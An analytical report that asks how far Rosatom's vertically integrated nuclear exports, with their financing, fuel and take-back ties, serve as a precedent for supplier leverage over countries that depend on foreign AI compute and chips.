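# Supplier power in nuclear exports and in AI computing: how far the Rosatom precedent carries over

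## What a country buys when it buys a reactor or AI computing

A country new to nuclear power orders its reactor from a foreign vendor and usually buys the fuel abroad too. A country that wants to train or run advanced AI models needs processing capacity, known as compute, which it gets by importing specialised chips or renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. In both cases the buyer may come to depend on the seller, and the seller's government may try to exploit that dependence.

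Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is the leading nuclear exporter. In *The Geopolitics of Russia's Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War*, Jane Nakano of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counted at least 20 Russian-built units under construction in seven foreign countries as of February 2026. By October, new units in Bangladesh and China were nearing commercial operation, according to *Rosatom advances nuclear projects abroad* (Digges, 2026). Analysts disagree about how much power these exports give Moscow over its clients. It is even less clear whether the United States, Taiwan, China or a handful of companies have similar power over countries that need AI compute.

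### From uranium ore to spent fuel

The nuclear chain starts at a mine. Uranium is about as common as tin, and more than a dozen countries produce it, but about two thirds of the output comes from Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia, according to Maden's *A guide* for the trade outlet World Nuclear News. Miners either dig the ore out or dissolve the uranium underground and pump it up. Once extracted and dried, it becomes a uranium oxide powder called yellowcake.

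Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that produces most of a reactor's energy, and most reactors need fuel with 3.5% to 5%. Enrichment raises the share. It works on a gas, so a conversion plant first turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride. Canada, China, France, Russia and the United States have commercial conversion plants. The enrichment plant then feeds the gas into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units. Governments control enrichment plants closely because the process can continue to 90% and beyond, which is weapons material. The plants are also very expensive. Orano, Urenco and Rosatom dominate the international market, while CNNC supplies China.

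Up to this stage, batches of uranium are largely interchangeable. Australian uranium can go to Canada for conversion, to Britain for enrichment and to Sweden for fabrication on its way to a reactor in South Africa. Companies often swap equivalent quantities to avoid shipping it.

That ends with fabrication. The fabricator turns the enriched gas back into an oxide powder, presses it into pellets about a centimetre across, bakes them at over 1,400°C and packs them into long metal tubes. A bundle of these tubes is a fuel assembly, and each assembly suits only the type of reactor it was designed for. Russia's VVER pressurised-water reactors, for example, take hexagonal assemblies of their own pattern. Most of the main fabricators are reactor vendors or belong to one, Maden writes, and they usually supply the first core and the early reloads of the reactors they design. A country that picks a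 reactor is therefore usually also picking its fuel supplier for at least some years.

The vendor designs and builds the plant and may also bring the financing. For Russian projects, the Russian state provides most of the loan capital, according to *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research centre on eastern Europe. Once the reactor is running, the operator replaces 25% to 30% of the fuel about once a year, and each fuel assembly stays in the core for three to six years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's brochure *The nuclear fuel cycle* (2011). If the supplier stopped delivering, the plant could keep running on the fuel already in its core, but probably not far past the next refuelling unless it had spare assemblies in store.

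Spent fuel is hot and highly radioactive when it leaves the reactor, so the operator keeps it under water for a few years before moving it to longer-term storage in pools or dry casks. The country can then bury it deep underground or have it reprocessed to recover the reusable uranium and plutonium, which make up about 96% and 1% of it. A supplier that takes the fuel back spares its client this decision, which is a considerable benefit to a small country with one or two reactors.

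### From chip design to a cloud service

Uranium runs through the nuclear supply chain, but no single material runs through the AI chain in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a network of specialised industries and follows one product through it, the AI accelerator, which is a chip specialised for training and running AI models.

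Making an accelerator starts with its design. A modern accelerator has billions of transistors, which engineers can arrange only with electronic design automation software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Nvidia, the main seller of accelerators, leaves the manufacturing to others, as many chip designers do. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators, for use in their own data centres.

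A chip factory then needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use it. The factory also needs equipment for depositing, etching, cleaning and inspecting layers of material, from firms such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, and a gap in any one type of machine holds up the rest.

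Advanced processors are mostly made in Taiwan, by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Marciniak argues that a shortage of even a cheap chemical can halt production if it has to be extraordinarily pure and the factory needs a long time to approve a new source.

An accelerator also needs memory close by, because large models constantly move data between memory and the processor. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory as stacks of chips. Advanced packaging, where TSMC is again the main supplier, joins the stacks and the processor into one unit. The research group Epoch AI divides the estimated cost of making an accelerator into the processor die, the packaging, the memory, and smaller items such as the board.

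Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packaged chips into servers. A data-centre operator adds networking, power and cooling, and a cloud company (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest) rents out the result. Some customers rent the machines by the hour, while others only send requests to a finished model through a programming interface. Governments usually seem to do the latter. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and almost every other state reaches it through cloud services and interfaces.

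Several companies operate at more than one stage of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. Google does all of this and also designs chips. But no company or country controls the whole chain. Marciniak states that an Nvidia accelerator is not made in one integrated factory. The United States relies on Asian factories, Taiwan's factories rely on imported machines, and ASML relies on specialised suppliers of optics and lasers.

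### What Rosatom is

Rosatom descends from the Soviet ministry for the nuclear industry. That ministry became Russia's Ministry for Atomic Energy in 1992, a federal agency in 2004 and, under a 2007 law, a state corporation (World Nuclear News, *Russian law increases Rosatom's political authority*, 2017). The environmental organisation Bellona (2007) described the corporation as covering the entire Russian nuclear industry, from uranium mining and enrichment to decommissioning and waste disposal, with the nuclear weapons complex as one of its three branches.

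The first purpose listed in Rosatom's founding statute, Federal Law 317-FZ (2007), is to carry out state policy on atomic energy. As enacted, the law allows Rosatom to earn money only where this serves its listed purposes, and Rosatom must spend any profit on them. Ordinary bankruptcy law does not apply to Rosatom. The president appoints and dismisses the director general and the supervisory board, the government approves the long-term programme, and either can assign Rosatom tasks. Sergey Kirienko stepped down as head of Rosatom in 2016 to become first deputy head of Vladimir Putin's presidential administration.

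Rosatom nonetheless has a fair amount of autonomy. Other state bodies may interfere in its work only where federal law allows it, and it needs no Russian agency's approval to build or finance reactors abroad. It is also a commercial business, with overseas revenue of $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Interfax's *Rosatom plans to sign new contracts in 2026* (2026). Some of its customers have no Russian reactors. According to OSW, Rosatom subsidiaries supplied around 15% of enriched uranium deliveries to the European Union and 20% of American demand in 2024. The statute plainly allows Rosatom to serve both profit and foreign policy, so it is hard to tell from its text how far a given contract serves each.

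### The argument in five claims

The case for treating Rosatom as a warning about AI compute comes down to these claims:

1. One state-owned company controlled several successive stages of the nuclear supply chain, which is what economists call vertical integration.
2. Its clients became dependent on it for decades. Had it stopped supplying them, they would have suffered a serious loss even after doing what they could to replace it.
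3. That dependence gave the Russian state leverage, the ability to change its clients' conduct by threatening or granting supply.
4. AI compute has the features that produced the leverage.
5. Rules on procurement, exports and assured supply can reduce it.

One could accept the first two claims and reject the third. A country might rely on Russian fuel for half a century without changing any policy because of it, since a supplier that cuts off one client loses the income and alarms all the others. To show leverage, one has to look at what governments did, because a list of contracts cannot settle the question.

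The comparison also depends on what gave Russia its hold, if it had one. If it was vertical integration, the AI supply chain looks like a poor match, since no one owns it from end to end. But the hold may have come from something narrower, such as being the only maker of a fuel assembly. In that case, one company at a single stage of the AI chain could have the same power.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes something like the narrower view. An AI system needs every layer of inputs beneath it, so whoever controls an input that no one else can supply also controls the output. Akimitsu sees losing such an input as a greater danger than paying more for it. An upstream input is usually such a small part of the final cost that even a steep price rise barely changes the total, whereas losing the input stops production. The political half of the idea predates AI. Albert Hirschman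 argued in 1945 that a large state can draw smaller partners into trade and then exploit their dependence. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a modern form, in which a state with jurisdiction over a hub of a global network can shut others out or monitor what passes through.

Jurisdiction is the important word there, I would say, for the comparison with Rosatom.

Russia owns its nuclear exporter, Rosatom, outright. Because the United States does not own Nvidia or Microsoft, any comparable power it has over their customers has to come from law.

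### When a precedent carries over

Arguing from precedent means claiming that certain features caused a result once, that the same features are present again, and that a similar result is therefore likely. The argument fails if something else caused the first result, or if the new case lacks the features that caused it.

For supplier power, the general resemblance between reactors and AI computing matters less than the time and trouble of switching suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border. That matters for stopping smugglers, but it doesn't affect whether a ministry that rents foreign compute could find another provider. Switching can be hard in both industries, since a buyer who changes to another make of chip may have to rewrite software and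 retrain engineers. But a reactor needs new fuel assemblies every year or so, while a chip needs no such resupply, although, as Marciniak notes, accelerators lose their value quickly as better ones appear.

Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, but mostly for purposes other than studying supplier power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The dependence of reactor buyers on their suppliers is not among them. No published work appears to compare Rosatom with AI compute directly, so anyone making the comparison has to draw on separate studies of the two industries.

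The usual analogy compares AI chips to bomb material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likens a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and suggests that regulators might track chips as they now track enrichment capacity, which determines how soon a state could make a weapon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the number of manufacturers. Each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the compute supply chain have only one. The paper treats this as an advantage for chip controls, because a concentrated chain is easier to monitor. But the same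 concentration is a risk for a country that buys chips lawfully and wants to keep buying them, because it would have few alternatives if a supplier cut it off.

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) comes closer in method. It uses earlier strategic goods such as oil to reason about AI, treats dependence as one of three ways an asset can be strategic, and applies this to chipmaking equipment. But its example is American leverage over China, a rival, whereas Rosatom's customers are mostly states on decent terms with Russia.

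Hatz defends nuclear analogies against the objection that AI is too different. Hatz argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, warn against mistakes and open bold proposals to discussion even if the two fields are not closely alike, but that transferring a policy directly requires a close likeness. The argument from Rosatom also requires one, because it predicts a cause and its effect and then recommends remedies based on that prediction.

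Hatz also reports other scholars' worry that nuclear history is a sample of one and cannot be rerun. The problem is a little milder for Rosatom, whose many clients have not all behaved alike. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Finland cancelled a Russian plant on which construction had not yet begun, while Hungary kept its project and obtained an exemption for it from European Union sanctions. The two cases can be compared, but Rosatom's clients were not a random sample. CSIS attributes Hungary's persistence partly to its government's comfort with Russia's political orientation. Such a government is more likely to order a Russian reactor in the first place and to take Russia's side later, whether or not the reactor gives Moscow any leverage over it.

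## One state firm for the whole life of a plant

Rosatom is vertically integrated, meaning that it controls successive stages from uranium mining to servicing finished reactors. This integration is easy to confuse with Rosatom's size or its habit of selling many things in one contract.

A company can sell a great deal at one stage without working at the others. Urenco is one of the largest enrichers in the world but builds no reactors. Rosatom's size depends on what one counts. It claims nearly 90% of the export market for nuclear technology. OSW objects that by the end of 2025 Rosatom had agreements for only 22 reactors, in seven countries, out of 60 to 70 under construction worldwide. But the worldwide total includes the many reactors that China and others are building for themselves, so both figures could be right.

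Bundling, or selling several things in one contract, is a feature of a deal rather than of a company. Western vendors can bundle too, but they have to assemble a large consortium, which complicates and slows their projects. Rosatom can also sell one thing at a time, as when it supplies enriched uranium to American utilities that run no Russian reactors. A client could in principle replace a company that left a consortium and keep the others, but if Moscow ordered Rosatom to stop, the client could lose its builder, fuel supplier and lender on the same day.

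China buys from the same integrated company but depends on it far less. At the Tianwan and Xudabao plants, the state-owned CNNC builds everything except the part that houses the reactor. China pays the whole cost and will make the fuel itself under a Russian licence. Integration lets Rosatom offer the whole chain, but how much of it a client takes depends on the contract.

### The package in the order a client meets it

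The package usually starts with an intergovernmental agreement, a treaty that settles who will build the plant and on what main terms. Turkey signed one in 2010 and Hungary in 2014. Because the treaty binds later governments and neither side can change it alone, a new cabinet that dislikes the terms has to negotiate with the Russian state as well as the contractor.

Russia also lends its clients money to build the plants. It is lending Bangladesh 90% of the cost of its plant, and it agreed to lend Hungary up to €10 billion, or 80% of the cost. India has needed less as its Kudankulam site has grown. Russia undertook to cover about 85% of the work on the first four reactors there and about 50% on the next two. Repayment takes decades. Hungary's 2014 financing agreement, for example, spreads it over 21 years. A client that cancels the plant still owes whatever it has borrowed. Because the loan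 is for a Russian plant, a client that changed builder would probably have to find most of the money again.

The construction contract makes Rosatom responsible for engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) until the plant is built. Leaving halfway is difficult because a different vendor would normally bring a different reactor, which the national regulator then has to examine from the beginning. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at Bellona, estimates that replacing Rosatom in Hungary could add five to ten years (Digges, 2026, *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence*).

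Rosatom also trains the staff. Operators learn on one make of reactor and would need retraining for another. This tie probably loosens more over time than the others, though, because the supplier can't take back what operators have learned.

Fuel is different because the client regularly needs more of it. Operators at Rooppur, the Bangladeshi plant, loaded 163 fuel assemblies into the first reactor. If they replace the usual 25% to 30% about once a year, they will need roughly 40 to 50 new ones each time. The reactor's design life is 60 years, with a possible extension of 20. Fuel contracts are long but much shorter than that, and after one runs out, the client is still tied to its supplier if no one else makes an assembly that fits. Bangladesh had little reason to fear a fuel shortage at start-up, because the first batch reached the site in October 2023, three years before the reactor first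 ran.

Maintenance can prolong the relationship further. Hungary's four existing reactors at Paks, all VVERs, started up between 1982 and 1987. The government wants to keep them running into the 2050s and expects to know by 2029 whether it can. If it succeeds, and Rosatom helps with the work as expected, a supply relationship that began under the Soviet Union will have lasted about seventy years.

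The last service in the chain is spent-fuel take-back, which Russia agreed in 2017 to provide for Rooppur. The client then needs no national repository for the fuel itself, but reprocessing leaves highly radioactive waste, and the two countries have to settle who keeps it. Take-back gives the supplier less power over the client than fresh fuel does. If Russia refused a shipment, the reactor could keep running until its storage pool was full, and the operator could use that time to build more storage. Hungary, similarly, sent spent fuel from Paks to Russia until the late 1990s and has since kept it in a dry store beside the plant.

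### Akkuyu, Rooppur and Paks II

Turkey, Bangladesh and Hungary have all ordered the same model of reactor, the 1,200-megawatt VVER-1200, but on different terms.

| | Akkuyu, Turkey | Rooppur, Bangladesh | Paks II, Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Four | Two | Two |
| Contract | Build-own-operate | EPC | EPC |
| Owner | Rosatom's project company | Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission | Hungarian state company |
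| What the client owes | A fixed price for about half the electricity | Repayment of a loan of about $11.4 billion | Repayment of a loan of up to €10 billion |
| Who mainly bears delay and overruns | Rosatom | Bangladesh, unless the contract shifts them to Rosatom | Hungary, unless the contract shifts them to Rosatom |
| Early December 2026 | First unit in testing | First unit on trial, connected to the grid | Under construction and under government review |

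Rosatom's project company owns the Akkuyu plant in Turkey, pays for it, and earns its money back by selling electricity, so Turkey has no debt to Russia for the reactors. The 2010 agreement guarantees part of that income by requiring Turkey's state electricity trader to buy 70% of the output of the first two units and 30% of the output of the other two, for 15 years from each unit's start, at an average of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. If all four units ran 90% of the time, the trader would pay about $2.3 billion a year for half the plant's output.

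The guaranteed price does not rise with the cost of construction, so the owner pays for any overrun and earns nothing from a late unit until it starts running. In December 2025 Turkey's energy minister announced another $9 billion of Russian financing to finish the plant, according to CSIS. During a delay, Turkey goes without the plant's electricity, which should eventually meet about 10% of the country's demand.

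In return, Turkey has little say over the project. OSW points out that Rosatom can decide whether to sell shares in the project company, and that it dismissed a Turkish construction subcontractor and brought in a Russian one. But Turkey still regulates the plant, and its nuclear authority has to inspect the first unit and grant a permit before Rosatom can load fuel. OSW's description of such a plant as beyond the host government's control therefore seems too strong.

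That unit is not running yet. According to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026), engineers were testing it with dummy fuel in mid-November, and Rosatom's director general, Alexei Likhachev, hoped to load real fuel in December. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant Commissioning to Begin in December* (2026) that the first electricity was expected in January or February. The 2010 agreement aimed for a start within seven years of the construction permits. Turkey issued the licence in 2018, so the unit is more than a year late.

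Bangladesh, by contrast, owns its plant and carries the debt. During a delay, it owes interest on money it has already drawn but has no electricity from the plant to sell. Russia has eased the terms at least once, extending the repayment by two years and waiving a $164 million penalty, according to a 2025 Bangladeshi news report that OSW cites.

Rooppur 1 first supplied electricity on 17 November 2026, at 350 of its 1,200 megawatts, according to *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026). The plan was to run it for a few hours at a time, test it, and then begin a ten-month trial with Russia. Full commercial supply is therefore unlikely before autumn 2027. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, expects the second unit to start up the same year.

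Paks II is structured much like Rooppur, but with a richer client. Hungary had spent more than €2 billion by the time builders poured the first concrete in February 2026, including about €1.1 billion paid to Rosatom, according to Digges. Péter Magyar, who had suggested during the campaign that the price was too high, came to power after elections that spring. His new government ordered a review of the contracts and the whole investment in May, and by October it was exploring other contractors.

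Hungary's government has not yet decided what to do about the Paks II nuclear plant. The economy and energy minister, István Kapitány, told Reuters that the government would weigh every option and declined to say whether it might abandon the plant (Budapest Business Journal, *Hungary to Weigh All Options for Paks II Nuclear Expansion, Kapitány Says*, 2026). The decision will not come before March 2027 because the review needs more time than the government first thought, according to the Slovak news site Teraz.sk (*Rozhodnutie o dostavbe Paks II sa odkladá najmenej do marca*, 2026). Rosatom is still building the plant during the review.

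Hungary is a more useful case since its change of government, because sympathy with Moscow can no longer explain why it keeps the Paks II plant. Magyar's government wants to rely less on Russia and plans to stop importing Russian pipeline gas from late 2027, but more than six months after taking office it has not withdrawn from the project.

Cost is probably a large part of the reason. The Russian daily Izvestia put the price of ending the contract at €3 billion, though a Russian newspaper may not be neutral. Attila Sagodi, who runs the project company, said that the construction contract binds everyone who signed it and limits what the government can do (World Nuclear News, *Work programme being planned for next year, as Paks II audit continues*, 2026). Gorchakov adds that a break with Rosatom could extend to the four older reactors, which run on Russian fuel. His Bellona colleague Alexander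 Nikitin thinks the experience of Ukraine and others shows that a country can replace Rosatom at any stage if it is willing to pay.

The contract constrains Hungary, but that does not necessarily give Rosatom leverage. The dispute is about price and schedule, and in October Rosatom complained that Budapest had not answered its requests for talks. Paks II is the only plant Rosatom is building in the European Union, which gives the company a reason to compromise. Gorchakov suspects that Hungary's talk of another contractor may be a threat meant to get better terms from Rosatom.

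### Why newcomers choose the package

CSIS thinks overruns on Western reactor projects strengthened Rosatom's reputation among countries with no nuclear industry of their own. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, built by France's Framatome and Germany's Siemens, took almost 18 years from the start of construction in 2005 to regular operation. Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years to reach the grid. Rosatom's Rooppur 1 took nine years, and its Akkuyu 1 will have taken about the same.

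Financing is probably the bigger reason poorer countries choose Rosatom. OSW notes that Western companies usually expect the host country to pay part of the cost, while Russia can lend nearly all of it at low interest. Without such a loan, Bangladesh might well not have built a nuclear plant. A single supplier also suits a ministry that has never managed a reactor project and would struggle to coordinate a consortium. Spent-fuel take-back is another attraction, since a repository would be very expensive for the small amount of waste from one or two reactors.

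A government may know that it is tying itself to Russia for decades and still think the deal worthwhile, because it could not otherwise afford the plant. The first plant also does not seem to guarantee Rosatom the next one. Turkey has been talking to Canada and South Korea about new projects, and to China about a plant in Thrace.

### What the supplier risks

Russia commits a great deal of capital with no assurance of recovering it. Iran's failure to pay its debts has delayed Rosatom's work at the Bushehr plant, according to OSW. After 2022, sanctions on Russian banks interrupted Bangladesh's interest payments even though Bangladesh was trying to pay.

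Owning the plant exposes Rosatom more than lending does. Before construction starts, the investor can walk away, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the investor has spent the money on something it can't move, the host can press for terms that favor itself. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in the 1970s, writing mostly about mines and oil fields. Akkuyu fits the pattern well, because Rosatom can't move the four reactors and about half of its income there will depend on a Turkish state company paying its bills. Turkey could also raise taxes or tighten its regulations. If Russia shut the plant down to punish Turkey, it would also be shutting down its own investment.

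The treaty limits what Turkey can do about the price, and Russia can respond to pressure in other ways, including through its gas exports. Still, build-own-operate seems to leave the client with less to repay and more bargaining power than the word "own" suggests.

### Is Rosatom mainly out for profit?

Rosatom often behaves like an ordinary company protecting its margins. It has made clear that it will not finance the small reactors it is to build in Uzbekistan. CSIS reports that when sanctions blocked dollar payments from Bangladesh, Russia at first refused renminbi because it feared losing money on the conversion. On this view, Rosatom signs long contracts because they are profitable, as they would be for a firm that sells lifts and then services them.

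The lending is the weak point in the argument, because a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to put its own money into low-interest loans with no guaranteed return. But most of the money is the state's, and Rosatom is paid for its work, so the company can pursue profit while the state accepts a poor return in exchange for influence or to keep its nuclear industry busy. Other governments subsidise their exporters through export credit agencies for similar reasons, though rarely on this scale.

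The Kremlin also gives Rosatom jobs that have little to do with selling reactors, such as building up an icebreaker fleet for the Northern Sea Route along Russia's Arctic coast. The company's motives may not matter much to a client, because the Russian government could order it to stop a delivery even if every manager cared only about revenue.

### The order book

Rosatom's foreign order book is large but old. OSW counts no binding contract for a new foreign project in the past five years. CSIS counts one, a May 2024 agreement to build small reactors in Uzbekistan, which OSW had treated as still awaiting a detailed contract. Uzbekistan has since postponed pouring the first concrete from March 2026 to December at the earliest, partly over doubts about whether the small reactor is technically ready. Kazakhstan chose Rosatom in June 2025 to lead construction of its first plant but had not signed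 a construction contract by early 2026, and it picked CNNC for two more. Iranian media have mentioned eight more Russian reactors, but Russia has not confirmed this.

Rosatom's ability to finish the projects it has already sold depends partly on the Russian budget. Oil brought in half of the state's income before the war and now brings in a quarter, and oil and gas tax receipts in January 2026 were half those of a year earlier. However, CSIS notes that the deficit is only 3.5%. Getting parts is also difficult. When Germany held up electrical equipment from Siemens Energy for Akkuyu, Rosatom found a Chinese replacement, but the switch caused a long delay.

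So far, Rosatom's foreign projects have more often run late than failed. Of the big ones it had when the full-scale war began, it has lost only Hanhikivi in Finland, whose owner, Fennovoima, cited Russian delays as well as the risks created by the war. But a country choosing a vendor for its first nuclear plant today has to consider whether the Russian state will still be able to lend on these terms in the 2030s. If it can't, Rosatom will lose the part of its package that Western competitors have found hardest to match, and Chinese companies are well placed to offer it instead.

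## How dependence is measured

In this report, dependence on a supplier means vulnerability, the harm a country still suffers after it has adjusted its policies. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished this from sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it adjusts, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise hurts both, but if only one can switch to its own oil at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

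Natural gas and nuclear fuel differ in how soon a cutoff is felt and how long it takes to replace the supplier. Europe felt the loss of Russian pipeline gas in 2022 almost at once, but Helmeci and Goldman (2025) point out in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance* that American and Qatari shipments of liquefied gas have offset it. A halt in nuclear fuel deliveries might have no noticeable effect for months, but a country without another fuel maker could do little for years about the eventual shutdown of its reactors.

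Vulnerability is hard to measure because nobody can observe it until a supplier actually stops. Researchers estimate it from things they can count.

### Counting reactors

In 2023, Kacper Szulecki and Indra Overland published a dataset of Rosatom's foreign business. They started with Rosatom's annual reports for 2015 to 2021, filled gaps with reactor databases, trade sources and academic papers, and took missing project costs from press reports. They found that Rosatom had 73 projects in 29 countries when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The projects ranged from working plants to published proposals, and many had been stuck at the planning stage for years.

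One study estimated the share of each client country's electricity that Rosatom's reactors would supply in 2040. It added up the capacity of existing and planned reactors, assumed they would run at 79.8% of full output, the average Rosatom reports for its Russian plants, and divided the resulting output by the country's projected electricity supply. At that rate, the two 1,200-megawatt reactors at Rooppur in Bangladesh would produce about 17 terawatt-hours a year.

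The highest shares in the European Union were Hungary's 42% and Bulgaria's 37%. Belarus had a share of 34%, Uzbekistan 20% and Bangladesh 12%. Egypt, Iran and Turkey had shares between 6% and 10%, India below 3% and China below 1%.

These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that every planned reactor gets built. For Armenia, the result is 111% of projected demand. Szulecki and Overland suggest that Armenia may expect to need more power than projected, or plan to export the surplus. It may also not build all the reactors.

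They also scored how closely each country works with Russia on nuclear energy, from 0.1 point for a memorandum of understanding to 1 point for a working plant. Each type of cooperation counts once, however many reactors it covers. China and India score near the top, although Russian reactors supply little of their electricity. They acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective.

### Five kinds of dependence

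Szulecki and Overland distinguish five kinds of dependence, each with its own risk for the client. First-order infrastructural dependence is reliance on a plant or supply line that a foreign party controls, and the risk is a disruption, perhaps disguised as a technical fault. Second-order infrastructural dependence is reliance on the supplier's know-how, unique technology and experts, whose presence on site could make sabotage easier. Economic dependence comes from loans and guaranteed electricity purchases, which can constrain a government's choices and invite corruption. Personal dependence comes from training, scholarships and friendships, and can lead to lobbying or espionage. Institutional dependence consists of the official contacts that develop during long cooperation and give Russia a channel for diplomacy.

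The last two are probably better described as influence than as dependence. An engineer who trained in Russia may favour Rosatom throughout their career, but their country would lose little if Russia stopped offering scholarships. The infrastructural kinds fit the definition best. Loans fit it during construction, when a lender that stopped paying could leave the client with an unfinished plant.

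### What a share of electricity leaves out

The share of a country's electricity that comes from Russian-built reactors shows how much power it would lose if they stopped, but not whether a break with Rosatom would stop them, or how soon. Bulgaria and Belarus have similar shares, but Westinghouse (2026), the American reactor and fuel company, reported in April that its fuel made up half the core of one Bulgarian reactor, whereas no independent company appears to offer fuel for the VVER-1200s that Belarus runs. Ukraine's Soviet-designed reactors produced 49% of its electricity in 2023, more than Hungary's projected share, yet by then Ukraine had stopped buying Russian fuel.

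The share also leaves out spare power stations and imports from neighbours. Szulecki and Overland think any disruption would be catastrophic in Armenia or Hungary, and that losing even 10% to 20% of supply can cause a blackout. That seems right for a sudden shutdown. If Rosatom only stopped delivering fuel, the grid operator would normally have months to arrange other power, though possibly at a high price.

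The authors themselves warn that the share can understate Russia's influence in Hungary and Slovakia, because both have also relied on Russia for fuel.

### Why fuel is the hardest link

Helmeci and Goldman argue that the greatest leverage in the nuclear trade comes from supplying fuel rather than building reactors. Uranium is interchangeable up to fabrication, so Ukraine could arrange in 2023 to buy uranium hexafluoride from the Canadian company Cameco until 2035, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Ukraine*. Fabrication accounts for less than 20% of the final cost of fuel, and four companies dominate it for the most common reactor types, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel and its Fabrication*. One of them, Global Nuclear Fuel, mostly serves boiling-water reactors. That leaves Framatome, Westinghouse and Rosatom's subsidiary TVEL as the main makers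 for pressurised-water reactors such as the VVER.

Other parts can be nearly as hard to replace. Digges (2026) reports in *Urenco expands, Europe moves unevenly away from Rosatom* that Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant still imports some Russian equipment because other manufacturers can't make it well enough. But an operator can often repair a worn part or delay replacing it, while it can't delay refuelling for long.

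A fuel assembly for the older and smaller VVER-440 is a six-sided metal sheath holding 126 fuel rods. According to Westinghouse, it is 3.2 metres long and weighs 214 kilograms, including 127 kilograms of uranium. Eight grids along its length hold the rods apart so water can flow between them. The larger VVER-1000 uses 163 bigger assemblies, which have no sheaths.

A new supplier has to design an assembly that fits the reactor, and then the national regulator has to approve it. Engineers assess how the fuel will behave in the core and whether staff can handle and store it safely. The operator then usually places a few trial assemblies, called lead test assemblies, among its existing fuel and inspects them over several years. If they hold up, it starts loading the new fuel in full batches.

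Operators replace only part of the fuel at a time, so changing suppliers takes several refuellings. Until then the reactor has a mixed core, which the IAEA defines as one containing more than one design of assembly. Different designs can interfere with each other. For example, if one resists the flow of water more than its neighbours, more of the water will go around it, and it may not cool as well. The new supplier therefore has to design its fuel to work alongside a rival's, and the rival has little reason to share its data.

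The Czech plant at Temelín shows how long switching fuel suppliers can take, even with a proven design. ČEZ, the operator, began looking for other suppliers in 2018 and loaded six Westinghouse test assemblies in April 2019, which stayed in the reactor until 2022. It signed a supply contract that year and received the fuel in 2025. Experts spent two years assessing the fuel's safety in normal operation, its compatibility with the reactor and how to handle it, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse fuel approved for Czech Temelín units* (2026). The regulator issued the permit in August 2026. In November ČEZ put 66 Westinghouse assemblies into the 163-assembly core, and it expects the whole core to be Westinghouse fuel in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Temelín's first unit switching to Westinghouse fuel* (2026).

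According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Westinghouse supplied Temelín's original cores, but it made its last delivery in 2010 and the plant switched to Russian fuel. A Westinghouse-led consortium supplied fuel for Finland's VVER-440s from 2001 to 2007, then lost the business to Russia and shelved the fuel design. A buyer can lose a second source by choosing whichever offer is cheaper or better at the time.

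### Ukraine's switch, year by year

Ukraine inherited Soviet reactors and relied entirely on TVEL for their fuel. *Production of nuclear fuel for Ukrainian NPPs* (2025), by the state nuclear operator Energoatom, dates the first attempts to find another supplier to 1992. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Ukraine in 1998 and launched a project in 2000 to qualify Westinghouse fuel for Ukrainian reactors.

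In 2005 Westinghouse delivered six test assemblies for free. Operators placed them among the Russian fuel in the third reactor of the South Ukraine plant, where they stayed for four fuel cycles. Energoatom signed a commercial contract in 2008 and loaded a batch of 42 assemblies in early 2010. The core then held two Russian fuel designs and one from Westinghouse. Engineers had to expand the safety file considerably and develop new calculation methods to get this core approved, according to *Design and Performance of South Ukraine Nuclear Power Plant Mixed Cores* (2011). But in June 2010 Energoatom signed a long-term contract to buy TVEL fuel for all 15 of its reactors.

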